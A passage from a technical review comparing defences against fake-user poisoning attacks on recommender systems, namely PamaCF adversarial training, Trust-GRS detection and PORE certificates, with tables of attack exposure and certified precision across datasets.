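where η is the learning rate, which sets how far the model moves at each step. If ε is zero, the factor is still 1 + λ, because the combined loss is then just 1 + λ copies of the ordinary one and the model takes longer steps. With λ = 1, η = 0.01, ε = 0.9 and an embedding of length 1, the second copy of the loss doubles the factor, and the disturbance adds less than 1%. Ordinary training with a higher learning rate would gain most of the same advantage.

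The theorems show only that one way of training beats another in a simplified setting. Unlike a certificate, they do not bound how many recommendations a given number of fake users can change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis depends on the simplified model, and their main evidence for real recommenders is experimental.

### PamaCF in tests

The tests used place check-ins (Gowalla), business reviews (Yelp2018) and news clicks (MIND). The attackers added one fake user for every 100 genuine ones, or about 300 on Gowalla, to promote five obscure items that were on nobody's top-50 list. They did not know the model's internal details. The random and bandwagon attacks follow simple rules, while DP and Rev optimise the fake ratings.

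The table shows the percentage of genuine users whose top 50 recommendations included a target item, averaged over the five targets. The underlying recommender is matrix factorisation, the dot-product model described above.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | Random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla | Bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla | DP | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
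| Gowalla | Rev | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.079 |
| Yelp2018 | Random | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Yelp2018 | Bandwagon | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| Yelp2018 | DP | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| Yelp2018 | Rev | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.045 |
| MIND | Random | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| MIND | Bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.016 |
| MIND | DP | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

PamaCF had the lowest exposure in every row, 14% to 95% below the best alternative. (The Rev attack needed too much memory to run on MIND.) The absolute numbers are small. The strongest attack on Gowalla put the average target on about 73 people's lists without a defence and about 24 with PamaCF. Results also varied a lot between runs. For example, the 0.079 in the fourth row has a standard deviation of 0.039.

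Adversarial training does not always protect a recommender system. APR, for example, increased the targets' exposure under three of the four attacks on Gowalla and under the random attack on MIND.

The benefit also depends on the underlying recommender. Against the Rev attack on Gowalla, PamaCF cut exposure from 0.718% to 0.336% with LightGCN, which builds each user's embedding from the embeddings of items the user has chosen. With a recommender that uses a neural network instead of a dot product, exposure fell only from 0.210% to 0.186%.

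PamaCF also improved recommendations when there was no attack. With matrix factorisation, recall@20 rose by 19% on Gowalla, 11% on Yelp2018 and 8% on MIND. With the other two recommenders, it rose by 3% to 5% on Gowalla. In image recognition, by contrast, adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on clean data. Recommenders overfit easily because rating data is so sparse, and the disturbances added during training probably reduce this.

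Most of the competing defences took several hours per experiment on a single consumer graphics card. The paper gives no separate time for PamaCF, but each training step has to compute the worst disturbance before updating the model, so training probably takes two or three times as long as usual.

### Trust-GRS

Mu, Liu and colleagues, in *Trust-GRS*, combine detection with robust training. They presented the method at the AAAI conference in 2025. It is for recommenders like LightGCN, in which a fake user's influence can spread from neighbour to neighbour. The method relies on the observation that a model learns fake users' rows faster than genuine ones, probably because fake users resemble each other. It has four steps:

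1. Train for five passes through the data, then select the 0.5% of users whose rows the model has learned best.
2. Score each item by how many of these users chose it, using a version of PageRank, and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. Mark items with a score above 0.6 as fake. A user's probability of being fake is the share of their items that have this mark.
4. Train the recommender with less weight on suspicious users and items, and push their embeddings away from the genuine ones.

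Simply deleting the rows that the model learns fastest works badly. In a trial on data from Douban, a Chinese review site, some fake users always remained, the targeted items still appeared in people's recommendations, and recommendation quality fell by up to 41%.

Mu and colleagues tested the full Trust-GRS method on three datasets against 12 attacks, each with 5% fake users. In all 36 combinations, no genuine user had a target item in their top 50. Without the defense, the attacks had reached between 0.04% and 0.29% of users on MovieLens-1M. Some newer recommenders are more vulnerable because their training deliberately spreads embeddings apart. Two strong attacks reached up to 9.5% of users on these recommenders, and Trust-GRS reduced this to zero.

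That perfect result depends on the threshold in the third step. If the method used the scores directly, the strongest attack on MovieLens-1M would keep about three quarters of its exposure. A threshold of 0.8 still let some of the attack through. Stopping a future attack might require a threshold below 0.6, but lowering it marks more genuine items as fake and can reduce recommendation quality by up to 31%.

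The method may also fail against small attacks. On MovieLens-1M, 0.5% of users is about 30 people. If only three accounts are fake, at least 27 of these 30 are genuine, and the items they have in common are probably just popular. The rescaling always gives the top item a score of 1, so the method marks at least one item as fake even without an attack. Mu and colleagues report little loss of quality on clean data, but their main tests against attacks all used 5% fake users, over a hundred times as many as in a three-account attack.

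Mu and colleagues do not report a training time. The first stage needs five passes and the experiments used 30 in total, so training should take about as long as one ordinary run.

### How the defences fare against newer attacks

Xie and colleagues tested PamaCF against an attack they developed about a year and a half after PamaCF. In their test described earlier, with 60 fake users on MovieLens-1M, PamaCF was the better of the two training methods. The table adds an older attack and a second recommender, and gives the percentage of users with at least one of five target items in their top 10. The first column is estimated from the percentage gains they report for the older attack.

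| Recommender | No attack | Older attack, no defence | Newer attack, no defence | Newer attack, PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| LightGCN | 1.52 | 1.86 | 2.59 | 2.16 |

PamaCF removed about 48% of the newer attack's gain with BPR and 40% with LightGCN, similar to the reductions reported in its own paper. But without a defence, the newer attack's gain was three to four times the older attack's, so the gain that remained under PamaCF was still about twice the older attack's undefended gain. These percentages assume that PamaCF doesn't change the targets' exposure when there is no attack. Xie and colleagues do not report whether it does.

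The pattern was similar when the attacker wanted to reach women but not men. With BPR, the gap in exposure between the two groups was 1.1 percentage points without an attack. The newer attack widened it to 3.6 points, and PamaCF reduced it to 2.3.

The newer attack was not designed specifically to defeat PamaCF, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do even better by testing each set of fake ratings against a defended copy of the recommender. Computing the newer attack takes about eight minutes on one graphics processor, so repeated attempts would be practical.

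There is even less evidence for Trust-GRS, because all 12 attacks used to test it came from earlier work and none was designed with the defence in mind. Mu and colleagues plan to study attacks that make fake data behave more like genuine data during training, which would remove the difference that Trust-GRS relies on. Xie and colleagues found that the older attack's fake users form tight clusters, while the newer attack's are scattered among the genuine users. A defence that relies on fake users resembling each other may therefore work less well against the newer attack.

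The attack by Mao and colleagues uses so few accounts that certificates could in principle cover it. With three fake accounts on MovieLens-1M, the target's exposure rose from 5.4% to 6.5% of the targeted users. Results vary so much without an attack that this increase is at best suggestive evidence that the attack works.

Mao and colleagues tested two detectors on Amazon book data, but did not test robust training. They measured each detector by the probability that it ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one, which is 0.5 for guessing. An established detector from 2015 never scored above 0.22, so it usually ranked fake accounts as less suspicious than genuine ones. A simple detector aimed at the attack's statistical traces reached 0.72 with ten fake accounts. The attackers could reduce this to 0.61 and still get more exposure than an earlier attack, though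 only about half as much as before.

### Why the results are not directly comparable

Certificates and tests of robust training cover different attacks and use different measures. PORE's certificates guarantee a minimum precision under any attack with up to a given number of fake users, including attacks that only aim to make the recommendations worse. Tests of robust training mostly measure how often attackers get a chosen item onto people's recommendation lists.

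On Gowalla, the four promotion attacks lowered the undefended recommender's recall@20 by at most 6%. The attackers weren't trying to lower recall, so even an undefended recommender would have looked robust in these tests by the measures that PORE certifies.

The two lines of research also use different datasets, list lengths and numbers of fake users. The table therefore describes the evidence for each method without ranking the methods.

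| | PORE | PamaCF | Trust-GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality without an attack | Precision@10 from 3% lower to 12% higher | Recall@20 from 3% to 19% higher | Little change reported |
| Result under attack | Certified precision@10 of 0.056 with three fake users, down from 0.203 without an attack | Target exposure of 0.079% instead of 0.246% for the strongest attack on Gowalla | Target exposure of zero in 36 tests |
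| Fake users | At most 10 on MovieLens-100k and 27 on MovieLens-1M, by proof | 1% of users, in tests | 5% of users, in tests |
| Training cost, in ordinary runs | About 8,300 to 21,000 | Probably two or three | Probably about one |

The figures in the third row are not directly comparable. For PORE, the row gives the largest attack that any certificate could cover at the default settings, though most users' certificates cover only much smaller attacks. For the other two methods, it gives the size of the attacks that researchers tried. A result against one attack with 300 fake users does not guarantee the same result against a different attack with 300, or even with three.

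PORE at its default settings cannot help an operator who expects hundreds of fake accounts promoting products, but PamaCF would probably reduce the damage with little downside. Certificates are more relevant where accounts are hard to create and a guaranteed minimum is worth the computation.

### The gap between the certified minimum and the actual damage

Jia and colleagues report no attacks on PORE's own ensemble, so there is no measurement of how far an attack would lower its precision. In the rerun on MovieLens-100k, the worst-case precision with three fake users could be anywhere between the certified 0.056 and the 0.203 without an attack, apart from small sampling effects.

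Lai and colleagues made the nearest measurement by running a real attack on their node classifiers. The attacker adds fake papers, with up to five links each, to the Cora-ML citation network. The table gives the percentage of papers that each model classified correctly under the attack, and the percentage with a certificate. Of the two smoothed models, one uses settings chosen for accuracy and the other settings chosen for certificates.

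| Fake papers | No defence | Set for accuracy: actual | Set for accuracy: certified | Set for certificates: actual | Set for certificates: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6 | 81.4 | | 78.4 | |
| 10 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 0 | 77.8 | 53.3 |
| 30 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 0 | 77.5 | 30.0 |
| 50 | 76.4 | 80.8 | 0 | 76.2 | 2.1 |

With ten fake papers, the smoothed model set for accuracy kept 81% accuracy, although none of its predictions had a certificate. This is only weak evidence that certificates are far too pessimistic, because the same attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by just a tenth of a percentage point. Fifty fake papers are a better test because they lowered the undefended model's accuracy by more than five points. The smoothed model lost less than one point, while its certified accuracy was still zero.

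That certified accuracy of zero follows from the settings alone, so it doesn't mean that the classifier is weak. A node's label can have a certificate only if all the fake links are deleted in more than half of the random samples. With ten fake papers, these settings delete all the fake links in fewer than one sample in ten.

With 50 fake papers, the model set for certificates was slightly less accurate than the model with no defence. On the other network, Citeseer, it was more accurate than the undefended model (67.7% against 62.9%), but the model set for accuracy reached 72.9%. An operator who chooses settings by certified accuracy may therefore get a system that performs worse under real attacks.

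These results only give an upper bound on worst-case performance, because Lai and colleagues used an existing attack, and one designed for the smoothed models might do more damage. The numbers also don't apply to recommenders, where a fake user can affect a whole list and the proof has a different threshold.

A similar experiment on PORE would take fairly little computation. Making recommendations requires far fewer base recommenders than certifying them, and with three fake users on MovieLens-100k, about half of the groups contain only genuine users and can keep their old votes. With 1,000 base recommenders, testing one set of fake ratings would take about as much computation as 100 ordinary training runs. The attack would have to aim at lowering precision. A promotion attack has a different goal, so it would probably leave a large gap between measured and certified precision even if the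 certificate were tight.

### Robustly trained base recommenders

PORE works with any base algorithm, so an operator could train the base recommenders with PamaCF, which might raise the certified values. PamaCF applies only to algorithms with embeddings, such as BPR, and not to item-based recommendation.

PORE's theorem assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every group containing a fake user, so robust training can strengthen a certificate only by changing the votes of the other groups. Those groups contain no fake users, which makes PamaCF's improvement on clean data the relevant result.

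The worked example for PORE, which has three test items, gives an idea of the possible benefit of robust training. Suppose robust training raised each test item's vote share by 19%, the largest gain in recall that PamaCF achieved without an attack, and took the added votes from the rival items in proportion to their shares.

| Test items guaranteed | Fake users tolerated before | Fake users tolerated after |
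|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

The gain is small but worthwhile, and the estimate may be optimistic. PamaCF achieved its 19% improvement on a dataset with about 30,000 users, and a base recommender trained on 200 users could improve by more or less than that. The theorem's upper limit of 10 fake users would not change, since it assumes that all clean groups vote for the right items. Training each of the 100,000 base recommenders would also take two or three times as long.

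A larger improvement would require a proof that uses the base recommender's own resistance. Suppose someone could show that one fake user in a group moves each embedding by at most ε. The score of an item with embedding v, for a user with embedding u, could then change by at most

ε × (‖u‖ + ‖v‖) + ε²

A group's vote would be safe from a fake user if the leading item's score exceeded every other item's score by more than the combined limits on how far the fake user could move the two scores. This is easy to check for a trained model, but it is much harder to show that a fake user can move the embeddings only so far, because each group's recommender trains from scratch and small changes in the data can lead to quite different embeddings. PamaCF trains against embedding shifts of a chosen size, but its theorems do not show that the shifts caused by actual fake users stay within that size.

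Combining Trust-GRS with PORE would need more care. If an operator used Trust-GRS to weight all users before drawing the groups, fake users could change the weights of genuine ones. Groups with no fake users could then vote differently than before the attack, and PORE's proof would fail. Running Trust-GRS separately inside each group would keep the proof valid, but if 0.5% of users are fake, a group of 200 would contain about one, too few to reveal which items the fake users have in common.
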